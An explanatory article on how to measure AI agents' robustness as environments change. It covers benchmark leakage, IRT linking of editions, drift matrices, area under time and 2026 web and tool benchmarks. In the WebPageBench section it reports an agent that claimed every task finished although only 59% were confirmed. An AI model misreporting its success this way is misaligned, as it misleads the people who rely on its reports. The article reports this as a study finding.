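Suppose a model scores 10 points lower on new tasks than on old ones. Perhaps it had seen the old answers. Perhaps the new tasks are harder. Or perhaps the work itself has drifted, for example because software projects now use libraries that didn't exist when the model was trained. Write $\ell$, $h$ and $d$ for the points lost to each cause. A second model with an earlier training cut-off helps to separate them:

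| Model's training data end | Points lost on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| Before both sets of tasks | $h + d$ |
| Between the old and the new set | $\ell + h + d$ |

Subtracting the first row from the second leaves $\ell$, the part due to leakage. The method assumes that harder tasks and drift lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. A model that scores 5% can't lose 10 points, and one model's training data may be recent enough to include the new libraries.

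LiveCodeBench reports the clearest case of leakage. A base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released around September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from that September. GPT-4-Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, had seen none of these problems and showed no drastic change over the same months. This suggests the problems didn't become much harder, so leakage is by far the best explanation for DeepSeek's fall. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable. Anthropic's Claude 3 models had a cut-off in August 2023 and could have seen the early LeetCode problems, yet they showed no such drop, so a late cut-off makes leakage possible but not certain.

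The evidence from coding agents is less clear. Badertdinov and colleagues compared 13 model configurations on issues from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. Four of the models came out in 2024, so they could not have seen either set. They scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on the later set, so the later issues were, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, fell from 31.1% to 26.7%. Leakage would produce this drop, but so could chance, since the published percentages imply that the sets had only 117 and 105 tasks. Most of the other models released that spring held steady or improved.

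A gap is very hard to interpret without a model that can serve as a control. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 issues from January 2024 to April 2025. Under identical settings, the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new set. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting to SWE-bench. They support this by reporting that the agent solved 22.96% of the new issues from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects. But the first group has only 216 issues, so chance could easily explain the difference of 4 points. Even on the projects already in SWE-bench, the agent's success rate was little more than half its rate on SWE-bench Verified.

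Harder or faultier tasks could account for much of the gap. Engineers screened SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas software assembled SWE-bench-Live. Automatic screening for faulty tasks is still weak. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests are fair, and it agreed with human annotators 67% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%. In February 2026 the SWE-rebench maintainers began, for some tasks, to tell agents the names of the functions that the tests call. This removes the fault that OpenAI had found in many SWE-bench Verified tasks.

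### New tasks are not later versions of the same environment

Comparing two models with different training cut-offs can isolate leakage, but it can't separate harder tasks from drift, because each lowers both models' scores. To separate them, a tester has to keep the task the same and change only its surroundings.

Refreshed coding benchmarks use new tasks, but run each one in a frozen copy of its software environment. Zhang and colleagues built what they call a time machine, a server that offers an installer only the package versions that existed when the task's code was written. They had good reason, since old projects often break when installed with newer packages. But it also means that an agent never has to deal with changes to the packages used by a project it already knows.

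In the shop example, refreshing the benchmark means giving the agent a different shop every month, with new customers and a rulebook that doesn't change while the agent is there. The agent never returns to the same shop to repeat Mei Davis's request after the developer has renamed the refund field, so the benchmark produces no pairs of results in which only the environment differs.

Another problem is that refreshed benchmarks mostly compare new models with one another. A business that has used GPT-4.1 since the spring of 2025 would like to see the model's scores month by month, but SWE-rebench has retired it. The maintainers could rerun a few old agents in every edition at modest cost. That would show how those agents do on newer work, but a drop in their scores could still come from harder tasks, drift or both.

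### Putting two editions on one scale

Suppose model X scores 70% on the old edition of a test and 60% on the new one. Model Y comes out later and takes only the new edition, scoring 66%. Y did better than X on the only tasks both attempted, but a leaderboard that shows each model's highest score would put Y 4 points behind X.

Designers of school exams have the same problem every year, and they often use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models for results on individual questions. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, and the probability of success is

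$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Solving for the difference gives

$$\theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of them. Two editions that share no tasks and no models therefore have separate zero points, and an ability of 1.2 on one can't be compared with an ability of 1.2 on the other.

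Testers can link the two editions with *anchor tasks*, which stay the same in both. They first fit the Rasch model to each edition separately. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the old scale and 0 on the new one. Since the tasks are identical, the difference can only come from where each scale sets its zero. Adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale therefore puts both editions on one scale.

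Models that took both editions can do the same job. For a rough calculation, treat all tasks in an edition as equally difficult. X's results give

$$\theta_X - b_{\text{old}} = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85, \qquad \theta_X - b_{\text{new}} = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41,$$

so the new edition is harder by 0.44. Y's 66% on the new edition gives $\theta_Y - b_{\text{new}} = 0.66$. Y is thus 0.26 above X, and on the old edition it would have had

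$$\theta_Y - b_{\text{old}} = 0.66 + 0.44 = 1.10,$$

which corresponds to a score of about 75%. Y is ahead of X by roughly 5 points on the old scale, not behind by 4. The order was clear from the new edition alone, and what the Rasch model adds is the estimate for a test that Y never took. Six points on an edition of 57 tasks are only three or four tasks, however, so a single edition of that size would be thin evidence even for the order.

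The Rasch model fits some agent data well. Stanford AIMS, a research lab, fitted it to 80% of the results of 134 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and used it to predict the rest. Given one success and one failure from the held-out results, the model assigned the higher probability to the success 94% of the time. The model can therefore predict results well within one benchmark using a single ability score per agent, but the test didn't include a second edition. Stanford AIMS's data for SWE-rebench cover 6,271 tasks but only one agent, so they can't be used to link editions.

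### Epoch AI's capability scale

Epoch AI has put a large-scale version of this idea to use, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They then fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. To fix the zero point and the unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Every model in the data has results on at least four benchmarks, so the models tie the benchmarks together.

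Linking overlapping benchmarks produces a long series of comparable scores. Two strong models may both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, and two weak ones will both score zero on research-level mathematics problems, but the linked benchmarks can rank all four. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

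Ho and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Their formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, which is good for a single number per model, but it has clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found a second dimension, which he named "Claudiness", associated with strength at coding and weakness at vision and mathematics. The method also relies on average scores, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses, which matters more for agents than for models that answer in one step.

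### When linking fails

Leaked anchors are the most obvious danger. Suppose a new agent is no better than an old one, and both would score 50% on the anchor tasks if no answers had leaked. The new agent has seen some of the answers and scores 73%, so its ability is estimated one unit too high. It also scores 50% on the new tasks, which are therefore rated one unit harder than the anchors. Every later agent that does well on them then gets undeserved credit. Keeping the anchors secret reduces the risk, as does dropping any anchor that suddenly becomes easier than the others.

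This risk has already come up with SWE-bench-Live (2025), which adds 50 issues a month to its full dataset and keeps two subsets frozen for fair comparisons. These subsets could serve as anchors, but by December 2025 SWE-bench-Live was already warning that Claude 4.5 might have seen the answers, since the model's training data ran to July of that year.

Linking also fails if agents' abilities can't be measured on a single scale. Of the two shop agents, A is better at order tracking and B at disputed refunds. The old edition is 80% order tracking and the new one 50%, so A falls from 80% to 65% and B from 76% to 70%. Judged by A's scores, the new edition is harder by 0.77, but judged by B's, it is harder by only 0.31. If a third agent scores 66% on the new edition, its estimated score on the old one is 81% if we link the editions through A and 72% if we use B. Using many agents averages out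 these differences, but no single figure is right for every agent, because how much harder the new edition is depends on what an agent is good at.

Something similar seems to have happened on SWE-rebench in early 2026. Between the January and February editions, Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4%, which reversed their order. AI-Radar (2026), a news site, reports 51.7% for Opus 4.6 in January, 13.6 points below its February score. Between the two editions, the maintainers removed worked examples from the instructions, dropped an 80-step limit and added the function names. The gains therefore reflect both easier rules and different issues, and the rules may have helped some models more than others. Chance may also have affected the scores, since there were only 48 problems in January and 57 in February.

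Even a flawless link between editions of a test can hide drift. If a shop replaces its tools and every agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, linking the editions through those agents will show a harder test and unchanged abilities, although the shop now has twice as many failed requests.

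## How is robustness over time measured?

To find out how well an agent holds up as its environment changes, a tester needs results for the same agent in more than one state of that environment. It helps to test several versions of the agent as well, and to run each of them in each environment version. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*. For the shop, suppose the tester uses the same customer requests in every cell and scores each one by the rules in force at the time. The results (invented here) might be:

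| | January shop | April shop | July shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| January agent | 80% | 74% | 62% |
| April agent | 82% | 79% | 70% |
| July agent | 77% | 80% | 76% |

The agent stays the same along the top row, so its loss of 18 points comes from changes in the shop. The shop stays the same down the last column, so the rise from 62% to 76% is the effect of the upgrades in July. The shop's own records would contain only the diagonal (80%, 79%, 76%) if it upgraded the agent each time. Those figures fall by just 4 points, which hides both the 18-point loss from the changes and the 14-point gain from the upgrades. The bottom left cell shows that the July agent does 3 points worse than the January agent in the January shop, which matters mostly if the shop goes back to its old rules.

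The columns can also be calendar periods, each with the tasks that came up in it. This is closer to real use, but the mix of tasks then changes along a row too, so the tester has to separate the loss due to the changing mix from the loss within each type of task. A team that can't fill every cell should start with the top row and the diagonal, since the gap between them shows how much of the drift the upgrades have hidden.

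### When the provider changes the model

A row of results is hard to interpret if the agent changes without the tester's knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. At the time, OpenAI's customers could not easily tell when or how a model had been updated. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

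GPT-4's accuracy fell mostly because an instruction in the prompt no longer had any effect, so the drop doesn't simply mean that the model became worse at mathematics. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version supplied at an average length of 638 characters. The June version mostly gave a bare answer of about four characters. Without the request for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The June version also called almost every number composite, which produced a score near 50% because half the numbers in the test were prime. On a test of only composites, it would have scored nearly 100%.

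Agents are especially vulnerable to such updates because their harness has to parse what the model writes. Chen and colleagues found that both models made more formatting mistakes in the code they wrote in June, and a harness that expects only code may fail if the code is wrapped in extra marks. An update can also hide drift. If the shop's provider replaced the model twice under the same name, a tester who believed that the January agent was still running would record 80%, 79% and 76% and conclude that the agent was robust.

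Testers can guard against changes in the agent by requesting a dated model version, if the provider offers one, and by regularly rerunning a fixed benchmark, whose score should change only if the agent does.

### The temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, filled in large grids of this kind for image and text models, none of them agents. They trained a new copy of each model for every period, on all the data up to that point, and tested it on earlier and later periods. In their *temporal drift matrix*, the entry $M_{ij}$ is the performance on period $j$ of a model trained on data up to period $i$. They used three collections:

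| Data | Task | Periods | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, 1905–2013 | Classify the sitter as male or female | 104 years | 21 |
| 300,000 Amazon reviews, 2014–2023 | Predict the star rating from the text | 20 half-years | 19 |
| Titles and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, 2000–2025 | Assign subject categories | 26 years | 20 |

They summarise each matrix by the mean of its diagonal, the mean of all cells after the training cut-off (the *future score*), and the difference between these two means (*decay*).

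On the yearbook portraits, the models that were most accurate in their own period lost the most accuracy in later years. A large convolutional network, a type of model that picks out small local patterns in an image, averaged about 93% in its own period and 79.0% on future years, a loss of 13.7 points. The smallest of the plain networks, which have no built-in way to represent where things are in a picture, lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that sharp local cues, such as the details around the eyes, separate the sexes well within one era and then go out of date. On the reviews, too, the models that did best in their own period tended to lose the most. On the preprints, nearly all the models scored within a point of one another in their own period, and most lost about 3 points.

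Robustness didn't carry over from one task to another, either. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the steadiest of the 19 models on the reviews, but it was one of the two that lost the most on the preprints, where its score fell by 6.5 points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that the model families differ in size as well as design, and that the study has no formal significance tests.

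### Average decline

Decay is one version of the average decline, which is the simplest summary. For the January agent in the shop, the average decline is 80% minus the mean of 74% and 62%, or 12 percentage points.

A model whose accuracy declines little over time can still be inaccurate. The plain network that lost only 7.1 points on the portraits was right 62.3% of the time in future years, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The convolutional network lost almost twice as much but was still the most accurate of the 21 models on future years. Holzinger and Colletti say that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust once in use. This is correct if robustness means a small decay, but someone who picked the plain network for its small decay would have made many more mistakes. Their curves do cross when the gap between training and use is very long, but by then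 every model's accuracy is close to chance.

An average over the whole matrix also gives some rows far more weight than others. With 104 years of data, a model trained up to the first year can be tested on 103 future years, while one trained up to the second-last year can be tested on only one. The quarter of the models with the earliest cut-offs account for about 44% of the future cells, and those models learned from the least data.

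The decline also depends on how hard each period's portraits are. Convolutional networks trained up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, but those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3. The 1978 portraits were probably harder than later ones, since even the best networks scored below 90% on them, so the gain is unlikely to mean that the networks were immune to drift.

### Area under time

Researchers on malware had to deal with these problems early, because the makers of malicious software keep changing it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They trained three published classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each of the following 24 months. For each month they calculated the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. They then summarised the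 months by the *area under time*. If the scores in the $N$ months are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$,

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} + \frac{s_2+s_3}{2} + \dots + \frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right) \Big/ (N-1).$$

Each fraction in the brackets is the area of a trapezoid under the curve between two neighbouring months, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Some classifiers did much worse than had been claimed. Drebin, which is based on a linear model, had an F1 score of 0.91 when Pendlebury and colleagues mixed apps from all three years in training and testing, so its training data usually included relatives of the malware in the test. When all the training apps were older than the test apps, its area under time was 0.58. The corresponding figures for MaMaDroid, another classifier, were 0.83 and 0.32. A deep-learning classifier had the highest area under time, 0.64, although Drebin beat it in the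 first few months. Scores also depended on the proportion of malware in the test. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware scored 0.45 when 10% of the later test apps were malicious, as in real use, and 0.94 when 90% were.

Applied to the January agent, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{80+74}{2}+\tfrac{74+62}{2}\right) = 72.5\%.$$

An agent that rose from 62% through 74% to 80% would get the same 72.5%, and so would one that stayed at 72.5% throughout. The area under time is an average level in which the first and last periods count half. It measures how much good work a buyer gets over the whole period, but not how fast performance decays. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore reports the rate of decline separately, as the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. For the January agent, the three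 slopes are −2, −4 and −3 points a month, so the rate is −3. Using the median limits how much one unusual month can distort the result.

A single area can also hide a change of leader. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps, followed Drebin and the deep-learning classifier for four years. Over the full 48 months they are practically tied, at 0.50 and 0.49. By year, however, the scores are:

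| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Deep learning | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Over the first two years, Drebin and deep learning are about level, so the clear lead that deep learning had in 2018 disappeared in a larger sample. Results also depend on the starting date, an effect that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "Temporal Luck". The paper recommends repeating the measurement from several starting dates and reporting the mean and the spread. On one of its datasets, Drebin averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is as large as the gap between Drebin and deep learning in 2018. All classifiers tend to do worse in the same years, so comparisons over the same months are more reliable than the spread suggests. Malware researchers still use the area under time, as in *DRMD* (2025), and it suits agents as long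 as the full curve is shown beside it.

Anyone reporting such a figure should also state what upkeep the system received. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin each month on the 1% of new apps it classified with the least confidence, 709 apps in all, its area under time rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Retraining on all 71,988 new apps raised it to 0.82. An agent whose engineers fix its tool descriptions every week will likewise look more robust than the same agent left alone.

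### Has the agent fallen behind, or has the work become harder?

A falling curve may mean that an old model no longer fits the world, or that the newer tasks would be difficult for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with the same kind of model trained on the new period. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy in period $\tau$ of a model trained in period $t$. Their basic quantity is

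$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

capped at 1. If we take the agent of each date as the reference for the shop, the January agent has $g = 74/79 = 0.94$ in April and $62/76 = 0.82$ in July. So in July it achieves 82% of what an up-to-date agent achieves.

Three metrics build on such comparisons. The *temporal adaptation score* divides the old model's mean accuracy over later periods by the up-to-date models' mean accuracy in the same periods. For the January agent, this is $(74+62)/(79+76) = 0.88$. The *stability horizon* is the number of periods for which $g$ stays at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the January agent's horizon is one period, or three months.

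The *drift horizon* is meant to show when a change in accuracy becomes too large to be a fluctuation. It starts from $S_0 = 0$ and adds up the changes since training, minus a tolerance $\epsilon$ for each period:

$$S_h = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t,t+h) - A(t,t)| - \epsilon\bigr).$$

The drift horizon is the first $h$ at which $S_h$ exceeds a limit $\lambda$. With a tolerance of 2 points and a limit of 15, the January agent accumulates 4 points by April and 20 by July, so its drift horizon is two periods.

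On the yearbook portraits, the adaptation score helps show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from harder data and how much from an outdated model. One model from around 1970 was 99% accurate in its own period and 77% accurate in the years after. Its adaptation score was about 90%, so up-to-date models must have averaged about 86% in those later years. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 reflect harder portraits and about 9 reflect the model being out of date. This agrees with the dip that Holzinger and Colletti's networks show in 1978.

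On satellite images, the score separated models with similar initial accuracy. A pipeline based on contrastive learning had the highest accuracy in its own period (32.8%) but later kept only 63% of the up-to-date accuracy. Simple fine-tuning started at 32.5% and kept 76%.

The drift horizon works much less well. All six models tested on the satellite images have one between 6.0 and 6.7 years, probably because of how the values were recorded. Iovine and colleagues could follow the models for only six years and entered a 7 whenever a model had not crossed the limit by then, so nearly all the values are close to the maximum. They instead interpret the similar values as a common point beyond which adaptation stops working. One model's accuracy fell by more than half, from 16.2% to 6.9%, but its drift horizon is still 6.3 years because a model that starts so low has few points to lose. The formula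 also uses raw accuracy without the up-to-date reference, so it can't separate harder data from a failure to adapt, and it counts an improvement as drift. The stability horizon is defined as the *last* period in which the ratio is high enough, so a model that fails in its second year and recovers in its fifth gets credit for all five.

For agents, the main difficulty is finding the reference, because nobody retrains a large language model for each version of a shop. A newer model could serve as the reference, but if it is better at everything, the old agent will seem to have fallen behind even if the shop hasn't changed. The crossed design can check for this. In the table above, the July agent does worse than the January agent in the January shop, so its lead in July isn't due to general ability. A cleaner reference would be the January agent after an engineer had updated its instructions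 and tool descriptions for July.

### Best minus worst

Another common summary is the *range*, the agent's best score across environment versions minus its worst. The January agent has a range of 18 points. The range is easy to understand and reflects the worst score, which an average would obscure. But it ignores order, so it doesn't show whether the agent got worse over time. It is also above zero even if the versions make no difference, because scores vary by chance.

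Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 60% in each of six versions, and the tester draws 200 fresh tasks for each version. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 200} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of six independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the lowest. Noise alone therefore produces an expected range of almost 9 points. The expected range grows from 1.1 standard errors with two versions to 3.3 with twelve, so a benchmark with more versions will make every agent look less robust.

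Reusing the same goals in all versions reduces the noise. If the goals happen to be easy, they are easy in all six versions, so the effect cancels when we subtract one score from another. Say the agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of the goals and 25% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. With the same 200 goals throughout, only the luck of each attempt varies between versions, and the expected range falls from 9 points to about 6. Running every goal four times per version and averaging the results would halve the range to about 3 points.

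To check whether chance could explain an observed range, a tester can shuffle each goal's six results at random among the versions and recompute the range. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large a range chance alone produces with those goals and that agent. If the observed range is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the version affected the results.

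### How many tasks it takes

Small falls take a surprising number of tasks to detect. Suppose the true success rate drops from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With separate tasks in the two periods, each period needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

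tasks. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the bracket is $0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875$, and

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4875}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}530.$$

| Success rate falls from 60% to | Tasks needed per period |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 385 |
| 55% | about 1,530 |
| 57.5% | about 6,080 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Pendlebury and colleagues' rule of thumb for malware is to use at least 1,000 apps per time slot. That many tasks per period would be enough to detect a fall of about 6 points in an agent's success rate. With 115 tasks per period, the number in τ-bench's simulated shop, the fall would have to be about 18 points to be detected.

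Reusing the same tasks also makes a fall in the success rate easier to detect, because only tasks whose result changes provide information about it. If 10% of tasks go from success to failure and 5% go from failure to success, the net loss is 5 points, and about 470 tasks run in both periods are enough to detect it. With unrelated tasks, the results for a random pair, one from each period, would differ 49% of the time, mostly because of noise.

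Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A team that tests its agent every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the checks are independent, even when nothing has changed. It should use a stricter level or confirm each alarm with a new run before rewriting prompts.

### What agent reliability metrics cover

Drift matrices, area under time and adaptation scores all come from work on predictive models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has the most thorough set of metrics made for agents, with twelve grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The study applied them to 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times.

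Its robustness metrics correspond to one row of a crossed design. Each agent runs under normal conditions and again with a disturbance: injected tool faults, changed names and data formats in the tools, or reworded instructions. The metric is accuracy with the disturbance divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on faults and formats, but rewording the instructions still lowered the accuracy of many. The cap biases the metric slightly downward, because chance results above 1 count as 1 while those below 1 count in full. If chance gives the ratio a standard deviation of 5%, an agent unaffected by the disturbance will average about 0.98.

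None of these disturbances changes the right outcome. They include a renamed field but not a return window cut from 30 days to 14, so an agent could score 1 on every robustness metric while still applying last year's refund policy. Unlike real updates, the disturbances also don't build on one another, and the study tested each agent at only one point in time. It describes its format changes as a subset of the shifts that agents meet in practice, and it calls for retesting the same agents later to see whether their reliability holds or silently degrades.

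## How well do agents cope when websites and tools change?

Agents usually do worse after their environment changes, but how much worse depends heavily on what researchers change and how they choose the changes. The main evidence comes from four 2026 benchmarks. Each tests the same agent on two or more versions of a simulated website, set of tools or terminal. This corresponds to one row of a crossed design.

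### When a website gets a new design

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on six versions of each of three websites: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Versions 1 to 5 imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a minimal design that belongs to no period. The benchmark has 231 goals, such as finding out how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150, and an agent can attempt each goal in all six versions. The articles, products and right answers are the same in every version, so if an agent does better in one version than in another, the cause is either the design or chance.

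The versions differ in how they work as well as how they look. In the encyclopedia's 2001 version, the search box is at the bottom of the page, search finds only exact matches, and long articles have no table of contents. On the 2024 news site, an agent has to click a search icon before it can type a query. The 2025 shop shows pop-up advertisements. An average shop page has about 35 elements to click or fill in under version 5 and about four under version 6.

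Some agents read a page as text, for example as an *accessibility tree*, an outline of its headings, links and buttons. Others look at a screenshot, often with a numbered mark on each clickable element. Ishmam and Marino tested Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, with both kinds of input. Its success rates (%) were:

| Input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
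| Marked screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

The test set has 103 goals and the scores are averages over three runs, so with a success rate of 23%, chance alone would produce an average range of up to 6 points. Chance could therefore account for much of the 8.1-point range for text, but not for the 18.8-point range for screenshots.

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using screenshots are more vulnerable to change than agents using text. For this model, however, most of the difference comes from the three oldest designs, where screenshots were nearly useless. The step most like a redesign today is from version 4 to version 5, which for the shop means from 2015 to 2025. On that step, the agent lost 8.1 points with text and 7.2 with screenshots. Another model, Gemma-3 12B, had similar ranges with both inputs (6.5 and 7.4 points). The result shows that a model can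 fail badly on pages that look unfamiliar, but it's weak evidence that screenshots will work worse than text on next year's websites.

TimeWarp also tests agents on older web designs, whereas agents in real use will have to cope with newer ones. Models have probably seen many more pages like those of 2015 than like those of 2001, and nobody can yet test them on the pages of 2030. The models tested are also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and without extra training none succeeded on more than 30% of tasks overall. With unmarked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B has a range of only 1.0 point because it almost never succeeds.

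People scored 97.1% in every version, which Ishmam and Marino take as evidence that the redesigns don't make the goals harder. But participants first tried each task in just one version. They then repeated a task in all six versions only if they had got it wrong or if it was one of some that the researchers considered challenging. The identical scores therefore rest partly on the assumption that people would do equally well on the easier tasks in the versions they didn't try.

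### Changing one control at a time

A TimeWarp redesign changes many things at once, so a low score could come from the search box, the missing table of contents or the old-fashioned look. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) could separate such causes. It has six mock websites in Russian, including a hotel search, a grocery service and a railway ticket office. Each site logs meaningful actions, such as choosing two hotel guests, and the verifier checks the log for the required entries. The entry is the same whether the agent used plus and minus buttons or a drop-down list, so the designers can replace one control with another without changing the instruction or the success conditions.

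The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants made from 25 of them. Of the variants, 82 differ from the original in a single setting, although for 12 of these the setting is just a dark colour theme. For an agent $h$ and a control $w$, let $D_w$ be the original tasks and $V_w$ their variants. The sensitivity to that control is

$$\Delta_{h,w} = \text{success}_h(D_w) - \text{success}_h(V_w).$$

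This is a clean comparison, but Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet reported it. Their leaderboard gives each combination of model and harness one score for all 152 tasks, originals and variants together. Even with separate scores, the gaps would be imprecise, because each alternative control on the hotel site, such as a typed date or a native drop-down list of cities, appears in only five tasks. With one run per task, one changed result would move the gap by 20 points.

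The combined scores do vary a lot with the harness. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna succeeded on 59.2% to 79.6% of tasks, depending on which of five harnesses it used. It did worst with OpenManus, but Google's gemini-3.8-flash used the same harness to get the highest score on the leaderboard, 82.2%. With OpenManus, gpt-5.6-luna also reported every task as finished, although only 59% were confirmed from the log. A shop that relied on its agent's own reports of success could therefore miss a sharp fall in its actual success rate after a redesign.

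### When tools appear and disappear

A customer-service agent usually works through tools rather than web pages. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a program that generates successive versions of this kind of tool-based environment. ProEvolve represents the environment as a graph, in which the nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and the arrows are relations and tools that lead from one piece to another. For example, a tool that looks up a customer's orders is an arrow from the customer's ID to the order numbers.

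For a series of versions to count as evolution, Li and colleagues require three things:

- **Sequential dependence.** Each change starts from the current version.
- **Structural memory.** Everything that the change doesn't explicitly remove stays in place.
- **Coherent propagation.** Data fields, tools and access rules that depend on one another change together.

If a shop starts offering payment in instalments, it needs records of instalment plans, rules about who may have one, and a checkout that can create them. Adding only a new tool would give an agent a function with no data to work on.

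ProEvolve makes three kinds of change in a fixed order. It first adds a capability, such as alerts when a competitor lowers its price. Then it adds shortcuts, such as a tool that lists all refunds on an order in one call. Previously, an agent had to find each return and look it up separately. Finally, it removes or disables something, such as the shopping cart service. A language model proposes each change as an edit to the graph, and software turns the edit into working code and tests it. Li and colleagues ran this process 50 times from the same simulated shop, which had 1,000 products and 51 tools, and generated 15 tasks for every version.

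In each task, a simulated customer makes a series of requests and moves on only when the agent has met the current one. The score is the average share of these steps that the agent completes:

| Model | Start | After additions | After shortcuts | After removals | Removals vs. start | Removals vs. previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
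| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Four of the five models did worse after tools were gone than they had at the start, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, but completed fewer steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 repeatedly retrying tools that no longer worked.

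### Does ProEvolve isolate the effect of a change?

Li and colleagues call these comparisons counterfactual. They say the versions differ by a single controlled edit, so a difference in scores measures one specific ability, such as recovering from the loss of a tool. The design doesn't support this claim.

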